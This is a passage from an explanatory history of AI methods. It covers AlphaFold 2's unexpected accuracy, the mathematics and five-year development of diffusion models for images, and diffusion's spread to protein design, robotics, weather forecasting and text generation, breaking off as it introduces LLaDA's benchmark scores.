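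In December 2018, just after AlphaFold's first contest, AlQuraishi published a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, containing one of the few forecasts in this history to give both a score and a date. He wrote that if the trend continued from AlphaFold's level, the mean GDT_TS for free-modelling targets might reach about 85 in two rounds, or four years, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall fold would then be solved. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and he thought some colleagues were too optimistic. In a peer-reviewed version published in May 2019, he gave the time as about five years.

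Scores on the hard targets took one round to reach roughly the level AlQuraishi had named, two years earlier than he had forecast. The trend line for the hardest targets ended at about 85 in 2020. Counting only its first-choice predictions, DeepMind's mean score over all 92 protein sections was 88.0, and its median was 92.4. Those two figures include easier targets, so they aren't quite what AlQuraishi had forecast.

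Some people on Twitter credited him with predicting AlphaFold 2. "I most certainly had not!" he replied in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). The fine detail surprised him. He had expected the overall fold by about 2022, but scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and he might have said that this would require simulating the physics. Even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. He admits that he didn't write down the later date in 2018, so it is weaker evidence than the forecast itself. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022 and judged that the next best group after DeepMind was about on course for it, so his forecast was reasonable for the rest of the field.

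The people running the contest were just as surprised, and some were suspicious. Lupas and colleagues recall an online meeting in August 2020, when the assessors knew DeepMind only as group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory could test this with a membrane protein. It had tried for almost ten years to turn its X-ray measurements of the protein into a structure and failed, so there was no known structure to copy. Starting from group 427's predictions, the laboratory solved the structure readily.

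Kryshtafovych and colleagues were struck by how little the score fell from the easiest targets (about 95) to the hardest (about 85). In earlier rounds, accuracy had dropped sharply when a protein had no known relative to copy. Accuracy on the hardest targets also no longer depended on how many related sequences were available. In 2008 the organisers had introduced a separate contest for refining rough models, assuming that atomic accuracy would require physics or something like it. They now wrote that this assumption seemed to be wrong.

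None of this shows what DeepMind expected. But specialists outside the company were surprised, more by the speed and precision of the advance than by its direction. The Oxford student had chosen structure prediction for his doctorate because he thought the problem would take several more years of work across many lines of research, and he wrote that he might now need to change topics.

### Protein language models

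There were some published signs that language methods would work on proteins. In his 2019 letter, AlQuraishi listed several networks that learnt directly from protein sequences, including his own recurrent network, but judged them not yet competitive with methods based on alignments.

In the same year, Rives and colleagues at Facebook released *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences*. They trained a transformer to fill in hidden amino acids, as BERT fills in hidden words. They gave the model no information about shape, but its internal vectors still contained information about local structure and contacts. This was a much more direct transfer of the architecture than AlphaFold 2, because a protein sequence simply took the place of a sentence. But the model did not output a structure, and better contact predictions were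 still far from atomic accuracy. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have predicted that transformers would become useful for proteins, but could hardly have predicted that they would help produce a score of 92 the following year.

Facebook's MSA Transformer extended the approach to whole alignments, applying attention along their rows and columns. It came out in 2021, after the contest, but AlQuraishi thought Facebook and DeepMind had developed their versions at about the same time. If so, others could have arrived at this part of AlphaFold 2 on their own.

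Meta's ESMFold, released in 2022, dropped the alignment. A large language model processes a single protein sequence, and a network modelled on AlphaFold 2 turns the result into a structure. ESMFold is much faster than AlphaFold 2 because it doesn't have to search for related sequences, but it is generally less accurate. The language model presumably learned in training some of the information an alignment would supply. ESMFold kept the triangle updates, the geometric part of AlphaFold 2's design.

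### Folding with plainer layers

In 2025 researchers at Apple tested whether the geometry was necessary. Their *SimpleFold* uses general-purpose transformer layers throughout, without triangle updates, a pair representation or an alignment. It gets sequence information from one of Meta's protein language models and learns to turn random positions into a structure step by step, much as a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. The largest version has 3 billion parameters. On standard tests it came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 but did not generally beat it.

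As with the Vision Transformer, plain layers seem to have caught up once they had enough data. SimpleFold trained on roughly 9 million structures, compared with about 170,000 available from experiments, but nearly all the extra structures were predictions by earlier folding models, which had the geometry built in. The best DeiT image models had similarly learnt from a convolutional teacher. SimpleFold is good evidence that a network can run without the purpose-built parts, but it does not show that anyone could have reached this accuracy in 2020 without them.

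### What remains unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicted one shape for one protein chain, which is not enough to describe many proteins. Its predictions were much weaker for proteins that take their shape largely from the partners they bind to. Later systems, including AlphaFold 3, also predict the structures of proteins in complexes with other proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules.

Other proteins switch between shapes. One 2020 target, a bacterial transporter, can face into the cell or out of it, but AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were almost identical. To get the other shape, Jumper and colleagues had to remove most of the alignment and supply selected relatives. Proteins with few known relatives were also harder to predict. In a much larger test than CASP, accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence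 were still very good.

Predicting a protein's finished shape also doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. In 2020, AlQuraishi regarded most of the other gaps as engineering problems, since people by then knew roughly what a solution required, but he did not include the folding process among them. There was almost no experimental data to check predictions of it, and he thought a solution might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

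## From statistical physics to image generation

Diffusion models, unlike the transformer, came to image generation through borrowed mathematics rather than a borrowed architecture. In 2015, four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley adapted a technique from the physics of systems out of equilibrium to train a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data. The neural networks inside diffusion models came mainly from research on labelling the parts of an image. The method took five years to produce pictures as good as those of its best rivals.

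### What the physics supplied

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) started from an old problem in statistics. It is easy to write a flexible function that gives realistic pictures high values and unrealistic ones low values, but turning those values into probabilities requires dividing them by the normalising constant, which is their total over all possible pictures. Even a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 256<sup>3,072</sup> possible versions, far too many to add up their values.

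Physicists face a similar constant when they calculate free energy, which determines how much work it takes to change a system from one state to another infinitely slowly. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski showed how to find a difference in free energy from fast, irreversible changes:

average of *e*<sup>−*W*/*kT*</sup> = *e*<sup>−Δ*F*/*kT*</sup>

Here *W* is the work done in one run of an experiment, Δ*F* is the difference in free energy, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a physical constant. *W* varies from run to run, but the average on the left gives the correct Δ*F* however fast the runs are. Annealed importance sampling, which the statistician Radford Neal published in 2001, uses the same idea to compare normalising constants. It converts a simple probability distribution into a complicated one through a chain of small random steps.

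Neal's method evaluates a model already defined in another way. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead defined the model as the end of the chain. Each step has a simple probability that a computer can calculate exactly, so the impossible sum isn't needed.

### Turning a picture into noise

The forward process destroys a picture gradually. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly and adds a little random noise:

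*x*<sub>t</sub> = √(1 − β<sub>t</sub>) × *x*<sub>t−1</sub> + √β<sub>t</sub> × *e*

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the value after *t* steps, β<sub>t</sub> is a small number that sets the amount of noise, and *e* is a random draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The shrinking keeps the spread steady. If the pixel values start with a variance of 1, their variance after the step is (1 − β<sub>t</sub>) + β<sub>t</sub> = 1.

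Adding Gaussian noise many times has the same effect as adding a larger amount once, so a short formula gives the result of any number of steps:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = √*a* × *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a*) × *e*

The number *a* is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step *t*, and it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the original picture fades. For a pixel with *x*<sub>0</sub> = 2, *a* = 0.25 and *e* = −1, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 0.87 × 1, or about 0.13. In the most influential version, from 2020, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On that schedule *a* reaches 0.25 after about 370 steps and ends at about 0.00004.

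### Learning the way back

To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and reverses the steps one at a time. This works because each step is small, so the previous picture must have been very similar to the current one. If the steps were large, many very different pictures could have led to the same noisy result, and no single bell curve would describe them all. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cite a 1949 mathematical result that, in the limit of small steps, the reverse of a Gaussian (bell-curve) step is also Gaussian. The neural network therefore only has to predict a mean and a variance for each pixel.

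The connection to Jarzynski is closest in the formula for the probability that the model gives to a real picture *x*<sub>0</sub>. It is the average, over many runs of the forward process, of

*p*(*x*<sub>T</sub>) × ∏ *p*(*x*<sub>t−1</sub> | *x*<sub>t</sub>) ÷ *q*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *q* is the probability of a forward step, *p* is the probability that the model gives to the matching backward step, ∏ means multiplying over all *T* steps, and *p*(*x*<sub>T</sub>) is the probability of the final noise. If the steps were infinitely small and the learned reversal perfect, every run would give the same value and one run would be enough. Physicists call such an infinitely slow change quasi-static.

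Training maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, because the bound splits into a separate term for each step. Each term compares the network's prediction with the correct backward step, which one can calculate during training because the original picture is known. This turns the problem of modelling all possible pictures into a long series of ordinary prediction tasks.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences and several sets of simple images, with respectable results. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits on an estimate of log-likelihood, where higher is better. An adversarial network scored 325 and the training images scored 349. On "dead leaves", artificial pictures of overlapping circles, diffusion set a record of 1.49 bits per pixel, up from the previous best of 1.24. The model could also fill a 100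 × 100 pixel hole in a photograph of tree bark.

### Score matching

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, reached a similar method by a different route. They trained a network to estimate the score, the statistical term for the slope of the log-probability. The score gives the direction in which to change the pixels to make the picture more probable as quickly as possible. The normalising constant shifts the whole log-probability by a fixed amount, so it does not affect the slope. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) gives this as one reason why the score can be easier to model than the probability itself.

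Song and Ermon used the score to generate pictures with Langevin dynamics, a method named after a physicist who studied the random motion of small particles. The computer repeatedly moves the picture a little in the direction of the score and adds a little noise.

This fails when applied directly to photographs. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, so the network has no training examples in the regions where the process starts. The process also has trouble crossing the gaps between clusters of data. In a test with two clusters containing one fifth and four fifths of the data, its samples did not match those proportions.

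Song and Ermon solved both problems by adding noise to the training pictures at ten levels, from heavy to barely visible, and training one network for all of them. Generation takes 100 steps at each level, starting with the heaviest. When they used only the lightest level, they got no reasonable images.

Adding noise also makes the score easy to learn, because the score to learn points from the noisy picture back towards the original. In the earlier example, the original value has shrunk from 2 to 1 and noise has lowered it to 0.13. The score to learn is −*e* ÷ √(1 − *a*), or about 1.15, and the positive sign means the value should go up. Estimating the score is therefore the same task as estimating the noise, apart from a change of scale.

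### Measuring picture quality

Since 2017, researchers have mostly compared image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They run a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through Inception, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, and record 2,048 of its internal values for each picture. They then compare the two sets:

FID = |*m*<sub>r</sub> − *m*<sub>g</sub>|² + Tr(*C*<sub>r</sub> + *C*<sub>g</sub> − 2(*C*<sub>r</sub>*C*<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>)

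The vectors *m*<sub>r</sub> and *m*<sub>g</sub> are the average values for real and generated pictures. The matrices *C*<sub>r</sub> and *C*<sub>g</sub> describe how the values vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one value per picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real pictures had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5.

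Lower is better, and 0 means that the two sets match on these statistics. FID penalises a lack of variety as well as unrealistic pictures. The score also depends on which real pictures are used for comparison. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the leading diffusion model of 2020 scored 3.17 against the training pictures, which were the usual comparison, and 5.24 against the test pictures.

Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32 on CIFAR-10. This was not a record, but it was comparable to the 21.7 scored by SNGAN, an adversarial network from 2018.

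### The loss that made it work

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, connected the two approaches. They had the network predict the noise *e* instead of the mean of the previous step. Each term of the 2015 training bound then becomes a squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the step. That is almost the same as Song and Ermon's objective. Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights:

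loss = average of (*e* − *ê*)²

where *ê* is the network's prediction. To train the network, they take a picture, choose a step and some noise at random, calculate the noisy picture with the short formula and ask for the noise. If the network predicts −0.8 in the earlier example, where the true noise was −1, its error is 0.04. That prediction implies an original value of (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5, or about 1.65 instead of 2.

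To generate a picture, the computer starts with noise and repeats

*x*<sub>t−1</sub> = (*x*<sub>t</sub> − *ê* × β<sub>t</sub> ÷ √(1 − *a*)) ÷ √(1 − β<sub>t</sub>) + σ<sub>t</sub>*z*

where *z* is fresh noise and σ<sub>t</sub> sets its size. The overall layout of the picture appears first and the fine details last.

Dropping the weights changed what the network learnt to do well. On the 2020 schedule, the exact bound weights an error at the second step at least 25 times as heavily as the same error at the last. The noise at the second step is nearly invisible, so the exact bound rewards the network for accuracy in details that people can't see. The simplified loss shifts the emphasis to noisier pictures, where the network has to work out what they show.

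Ho and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10, all with the same kind of network:

| The network predicts | Variance of the backward step | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the previous step | Learned | Exact bound | 23.69 |
| Mean of the previous step | Fixed | Exact bound | 13.22 |
| Noise | Fixed | Exact bound | 13.51 |
| Noise | Fixed | Simplified | 3.17 |

The version in the first row is closest to the 2015 method, which also learnt the variance. Predicting noise instead of the mean made no difference under the exact bound, and a simplified loss gave unstable training or very poor pictures when the network predicted the mean. Only the two changes together produced the large improvement.

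### Why it took five years

The table shows that the loss was a major part of the delay, but the network mattered too. The original 2015 model has no FID score because the measure came later, but Ho and colleagues compare it with their own model on how many bits each needs to record one colour value exactly. The 2015 model needed at most 5.40 bits, and theirs needed at most 3.70 when trained on the exact bound. The simplified loss can't explain this gain, since it raised the figure slightly, to 3.75. A better network is the most likely reason, although the training settings had also changed.

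A shortage of computing power explains less. The CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on hardware that Ho and colleagues describe as similar to eight graphics processors, which is roughly what the base transformer needed in 2017. A well-equipped laboratory could probably have run the experiment by then if it had known which one to run.

Few people had a reason to look at diffusion models, because adversarial networks were doing so well. In an adversarial network, one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Training is often unstable, but the pictures are sharp and take only one run of the network to produce, whereas a diffusion model needed 1,000 runs. Even in 2020, Ho and colleagues took 300 seconds to generate a batch of 128 pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Variational autoencoders, another popular method, were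 fast but tended to produce blurry pictures.

The measures in use in 2015 may also have hidden the method's promise. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reported log-likelihood, which is a poor guide to how a picture looks. The 2020 model had the best FID among models trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, but on log-likelihood it was well behind a transformer-based image generator, needing 3.75 bits per colour value against 2.80. More than half of those 3.75 bits described differences too small to see.

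### Networks made for labelling images

The 2020 model used a U-Net, a convolutional network published in 2015 for marking which pixels in a biomedical image belong to a cell or another structure. A U-Net shrinks the picture in stages to capture its overall layout, then enlarges it back to its original size. Direct connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

A network that removes noise also needs an output the size of its input, which is why Song and Ermon chose a U-Net design. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used a convolutional network that processed the image at several scales, a method taken from research on labelling three-dimensional images. So the architecture moved from image labelling to image generation, while physics supplied the training method.

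Ho and colleagues based their U-Net on PixelCNN++, a 2017 image generator that already had this shape, rather than taking it straight from biology. They also borrowed two parts of the transformer, adding attention layers at one of the network's scales and using the 2017 transformer's position waves to represent the step number *t*.

The U-Net and the diffusion method both date from 2015, so researchers could in principle have combined them that year. The five-year delay was therefore mostly the time it took to find a combination of loss, network and settings that worked. It was not a transfer lag in the usual sense, because the 2015 diffusion paper had already applied the method to images.

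### Guidance, compression and transformers

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI tested changes to the network and introduced classifier guidance. At each backward step, a separate classifier calculates how to change the pixels of the half-finished picture to make the desired label, such as "malamute", more probable, and the step shifts a little in that direction. This makes the pictures more realistic but less varied.

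The 2015 paper already contained most of the mathematics for guiding a diffusion model with a classifier. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed how to combine a diffusion model with a second source of probabilities by shifting the mean of each backward step along the slope of the second source's log-probability. They used this method to repair and denoise pictures, but the second source can also be a classifier.

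*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the need for a separate classifier. Its method trains a model to predict noise both with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = *ê*<sub>label</sub> + *w* × (*ê*<sub>label</sub> − *ê*<sub>no label</sub>)

If the two predictions are 0.5 and 0.4 and the strength *w* is 2, the guided prediction is 0.7. In systems that generate images from written descriptions, the description replaces the label.

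Latent diffusion reduced the computation that diffusion models need by shrinking the data. An autoencoder first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works entirely on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, compresses a 512 × 512 pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. In *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, Shirvani (2026) credits an earlier kind of autoencoder with a central role in several successful diffusion models. That autoencoder was itself a rival image generator, but its pictures were blurry and diffusion models overtook it.

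In December 2022 William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their Diffusion Transformer (DiT) cuts the compressed grid into patches, much as the Vision Transformer cuts up a photograph. Many later image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, also use transformers. The noising process and the basic training task stayed the same, which is why "diffusion model" refers to a method of training and generation rather than an architecture.

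### Was it a jump?

On CIFAR-10, diffusion took the record without moving it much. These are the scores of models trained without labels:

| Model | Date | Type | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGAN | 2018 | Adversarial | 21.7 |
| Song and Ermon | July 2019 | Score matching | 25.32 |
| SNGAN-DDLS | March 2020 | Adversarial | 15.42 |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA | June 2020 | Adversarial | 3.26 |
| Ho and colleagues | June 2020 | Diffusion | 3.17 |

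The record fell by about 3.1 points a year between 2018 and March 2020. At that rate, the drop to 3.26 three months later gives

12.2 ÷ 3.1 − 0.25 ≈ 3.7 years

That jump came from an adversarial network with a better training method for small datasets. The diffusion model, published the same month, improved on its FID by 0.09 points, or about ten days of progress. Ho and colleagues trained their final model only once and reported its best FID during training, so the difference may not be meaningful. The same adversarial network scored 2.67 when trained with labels.

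As with image transformers, progress would have looked far more dramatic to anyone who followed only diffusion and score matching, where FID fell from 25.32 to 3.17 in under a year.

On larger pictures, diffusion was still behind in 2020. At 256 × 256 pixels, Ho and colleagues' best models scored 4.90 on bedrooms, 7.89 on churches and 19.75 on cats. StyleGAN, an adversarial network from 2019, had scored 2.65, 4.21 and 8.53. Diffusion took the lead on ImageNet pictures of that size in 2021:

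| System | Year | Type | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2019 | Adversarial | 6.95 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol | 2021 | Diffusion | 4.59 |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, with a second model to enlarge the pictures | 2021 | Diffusion | 3.94 |
| StyleGAN-XL | February 2022 | Adversarial | 2.30 |
| DiT | December 2022 | Diffusion | 2.27 |

BigGAN-deep was still the leading adversarial network after two years, so the earlier rate of progress was too close to zero for the jump formula to be very useful here. Within a year, researchers also retook the lead with a scaled-up adversarial network.

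Diffusion also brought improvements that FID does not fully capture. Dhariwal and Nichol found that their models covered the variety of real pictures better than BigGAN-deep, and matched its FID with as few as 25 runs of the network per picture. Diffusion training also avoids the unstable contest between two networks used to train GANs. These advantages may have contributed more to the spread of diffusion models than the small differences between the best FID scores.

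### What the inventors expected

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the method could, in principle, learn to fit any data distribution while remaining practical to train and use. They were more modest about its actual performance, describing their results on digits as comparable to those of other recent techniques. They did not predict that diffusion would overtake adversarial networks, and nothing in the paper suggests that they saw image quality as the main goal.

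Four years later, Song and Ermon, who were among the people closest to the idea, still doubted the original version. They called it "not very scalable" because it needed very small steps and, they wrote, had to simulate chains of thousands of them during training. Ho and colleagues kept the small steps but avoided simulating the chain by jumping straight to a random step. The formula for that jump follows from the 2015 forward process, so this obstacle was less fundamental than it had seemed. Song and Ermon were right that a related method could compete with adversarial networks, and their work supplied part of the solution.

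Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples. The remark suggests that experts didn't generally expect the result, though it doesn't show how likely the team had thought success was. In a section on broader impact, they listed data compression first, then wrote that diffusion models "might also become viable for creative uses in art, photography, and music". They gave no date or probability, but within about two years millions of people could make pictures with diffusion models. They also hoped to try the models on other kinds of data, and uses in audio, chemistry and robotics later followed.

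### Is the physics still useful?

Physicists continue to find thermodynamic structure in diffusion models. Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, define a kind of entropy production for each path from picture to noise:

Δ*s* = *k* × log(forward probability of the path ÷ learned backward probability)

For a perfectly trained model, this quantity is zero on every path. Ding and colleagues prove that its average is exactly proportional to the score-matching loss. They also prove that the average of *e*<sup>−Δ*s*/*k*</sup> is always 1, a rule in the same family as Jarzynski's equality.

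Two models can have the same average loss even when one underrepresents part of the data, for example by rarely producing one kind of picture. Ding and colleagues show that Δ*s* varies more from path to path in that model. They tested this on points arranged in eight clusters around a ring, where they could control the degree of underrepresentation. This variation could become a good diagnostic for image generators, but so far the result mainly explains models that engineers had already built.

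*Beyond Equilibrium* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that generative models need ideas from nonequilibrium physics to simulate complex natural systems. The methods it lists include Poisson flow models, which move samples along paths like the lines of an electric field, and a training penalty based on the equation for how probabilities spread in a diffusing system. The penalty gave more accurate probability estimates on synthetic data.

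Liu and colleagues' own experiment is less persuasive. They track a particle in a two-dimensional landscape that keeps rotating, and compare a diffusion-like method with one that assumes equilibrium. The diffusion-like method did better, as expected in a system that never settles. The test provides little evidence about image generation, and their argument is aimed at scientific modelling anyway.

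The physics seems to have mattered most to image generation at the start. The simplified loss of 2020 worked better than the exact bound derived in 2015, and later gains came largely from guidance, compression and better networks. Some newer image generators use flow matching, which learns a smooth path from noise to data and, according to Shirvani, can produce high-quality pictures in fewer steps. Liu and colleagues classify flow matching separately from the physics-inspired methods. The link to thermodynamics still contributes to theory, but neither of these two papers shows that it leads to a better image generator.

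## From image generation to molecules, robots, weather and text

In principle, diffusion works on any data that can be corrupted gradually, as long as a network can learn to undo the corruption. Protein shapes, robot movements and weather maps consist of continuous numbers, as pictures do, so the Gaussian noise used in the 2020 image model works on them with fairly small changes. Words aren't numbers on a scale, and adapting diffusion to text has taken the longest.

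### Designing new proteins

Protein designers work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold 2. They start with a function, such as sticking to a virus, then look for a shape that can perform it and a sequence that folds into that shape. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes how David Baker's group at the University of Washington turned its existing structure prediction network, RoseTTAFold, into a design tool called RFdiffusion.

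Like AlphaFold 2's structure module, RFdiffusion treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. The team added three-dimensional Gaussian noise to the positions. Adding random numbers to a rotation doesn't generally give another rotation, so they varied the orientations with a random walk through the possible rotations. After up to 200 steps, nothing of the original shape is left. The network learns to predict the original from the noisy version. To design a protein, it starts with random positions and orientations and repeatedly moves them towards its latest prediction. A second network then proposes sequences that should fold into the finished shape.

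Others had already tried diffusion on proteins, but the sequences often failed to fold as intended, even in computer checks. Watson and colleagues suspected that the earlier networks had learned too little about realistic protein shapes, so they started from RoseTTAFold's trained weights. Training from untrained weights for the same length of time gave far worse results. The training method came from image generation, and the architecture and starting weights came from structure prediction.

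The group made many of the designs in the laboratory:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bind one of five chosen proteins | 475 | 19% |
| Hold a short piece of the protein p53 so that it binds its partner | 96 | 55 |
| Assemble into a symmetric group of the intended size | 608 | at least 87 |
| Bind nickel | 36 | 18 |
| Form a 20-sided shell | 48 | 1 |

For the first task, a design counted as working if it gave at least half the binding signal of a known binder. RFdiffusion designs succeeded about a hundred times as often as those from the group's earlier, physics-based method. Watson and colleagues attribute a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and the other to discarding designs that scored poorly in AlphaFold 2. They estimate that with the same filter, the earlier method would have succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time, depending on the target. The average of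 those estimates is 2.6%, so the new method is about seven times as successful. That is still a large practical gain, because a laboratory can test 95 designs per target instead of thousands. The structure of one binder, which attaches to an influenza protein, differed from the design by only 0.63 ångströms.

Designers have since made binders for harder targets, including snake venoms and proteins with no fixed shape, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*.

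### AlphaFold 3 and invented structure

AlphaFold 2's structure module assembled proteins from rigid amino acids, which made it awkward to extend to drugs, metal ions or DNA. In AlphaFold 3, DeepMind replaced it with a diffusion module that adds noise to the coordinates of individual atoms. The network has to learn chemical details, such as the angles between bonds, when there is little noise, and the overall arrangement of the atoms when there is a lot. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*) also dropped the special treatment of rotations, which RFdiffusion had kept, after noticing that removing most of the old module's complexity made only a modest difference to accuracy.

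AlphaFold 3 was tested on 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. It was far more accurate than Vina, a standard program for fitting a molecule into a protein, even though Vina had information from the solved structure. The result doesn't measure how much diffusion contributed, because the test covered the whole system, which had changed in other ways too.

Diffusion also introduced a new kind of error. Where AlphaFold 2 had low confidence in part of a protein's structure, it usually produced a long, loose ribbon that biologists would recognise as a guess. A diffusion model produces sharp local detail in every sample, even where the structure is uncertain. AlphaFold 3 could therefore generate plausible but false compact structure in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues call this the biggest technical problem with the approach. They added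 structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold to the training data so that the new model would also produce loose ribbons in these regions. This greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The model usually gives the false structure very low confidence scores, which can alert a careful user.

Repeated samples from AlphaFold 3 don't show the different shapes a flexible protein takes. For example, the protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a certain drug is, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases.

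### Robot actions

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into movements. Researchers often train a policy to imitate people, which is difficult when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half the same distance to the right. A network trained to minimise its squared error will learn the average of the two routes and hit the obstacle. A diffusion model can produce either route, depending on the noise it starts from.

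*Diffusion Policy* (2023) applies the noise to a short sequence of future actions. The network removes the noise step by step, using the camera images as context. The robot carries out some of the actions, takes new images and generates a new sequence. According to *Crossway Diffusion* (2023), a follow-up paper, earlier diffusion methods for robots generated the robot's whole path, including what it would observe. That is impractical when each observation is an image, so the main change in *Diffusion Policy* was to generate only the actions.

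Over 15 tasks from four benchmarks, the new method beat the best existing ones by an average of 46.9%. Relative gains like this depend heavily on the starting point. Going from 20% to 40% success is a gain of 100%, while going from 80% to 90% is only 12.5%. The choice of network seems to have been fairly open. The original work included a new transformer for the task, but *Crossway Diffusion* built on the convolutional version because it performed better.

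### Weather

Weather forecasters need a range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces this range by running a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. The result, called ENS, was the leading ensemble forecast when *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) introduced a diffusion model to compete with it.

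GenCast generates the next state of the atmosphere much as an image model generates a picture. Given the two most recent states, it starts from noise and produces the state 12 hours ahead, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and running the model again with different noise adds another forecast to the ensemble. The grid has a point every quarter of a degree, or about a million points. Each point has more than 80 weather variables, compared with three values for each pixel in a colour picture.

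GenCast did better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and took 8 minutes to produce its forecasts. It also gave better predictions of extreme weather, tropical cyclones and wind power. The 97.4% figure doesn't measure how much better its forecasts were. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) also points out that the evaluation scored GenCast against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather it had trained on, but scored ENS against the Centre's own operational data. This avoids penalising either system for small differences between the two records, but it means they were scored against slightly different data. The 2025 paper, which tests a newer model under operational conditions, still describes GenCast as the state of the art for this kind of forecast.

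### Noise for words

Adding 0.3 to a pixel makes it slightly brighter, but adding 0.3 to the word "roof" means nothing. Some researchers got round this by converting words into vectors and adding Gaussian noise to those. It worked poorly at first. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, cite a finding that one such model needed 64 times as much computation as an ordinary language model to perform comparably. (An ordinary language model here means one that writes from left to right, predicting one token at a time.)

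Others changed the noise. In masked diffusion, corrupting a sentence means replacing its words with blanks. Take the sentence "Rain fell on the old roof", with each word as one token. A training step begins by choosing a random number *t* between 0 and 1, say 0.5, and hiding each word with that probability. Suppose this leaves

Rain □ on □ old □

The network, usually a transformer, predicts all the blanks at once, and training lowers

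loss = −(1 ÷ *t*) × Σ log *p*(correct word | partly hidden sentence)

where the sum covers only the hidden words. If the network gives "fell", "the" and "roof" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 2 × (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.92), or about 3.7. Dividing by *t* stops sentences with few blanks from counting for too little.

BERT was trained on almost the same task but always hid the same share of words. Varying the share trains the network on every stage between a full sentence and a completely hidden one, so it can generate text starting with every word hidden. Varying the share also makes the average loss an upper bound on the usual measure of a language model's prediction error.

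To generate the sentence in three steps, the model starts with six blanks. Suppose that after the first step it has

Rain □ on □ □ □

The masked share now has to fall from two thirds to one third. The network fills all four blanks, perhaps with "fell" (probability 0.6), "the" (0.9), "old" (0.3) and "roof" (0.5). The program keeps the two most confident guesses and hides the others again:

Rain fell on the □ □

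The last step fills both remaining blanks. An ordinary model would have needed six steps. The disadvantage is that the model chooses the words within a step separately, so if "tin roof" and "old town" are both likely endings, it may write "tin town".

Basic masked diffusion also can't correct a word once it has kept it. One remedy is to hide some of the kept words again later. Another is to train the network on sentences corrupted with random words instead of blanks, so that it learns to treat any word as a possible mistake. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with masking usually learn faster and predict text better, while random words allow faster generation.

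The number of blanks is also a problem, because it has to be set before the length of the answer is known. Most recent systems, including the most practical ones, write one block of text at a time, from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. This brings back part of the method that diffusion was meant to replace, and lets the systems store their calculations for earlier text, as ordinary language models do.

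### LLaDA and the ordinary language models

Nie and colleagues, from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, released LLaDA in February 2025. It has 8 billion parameters and a standard transformer design, except that every token can draw on later ones as well as earlier ones. These are scores in percent before any training to follow instructions:

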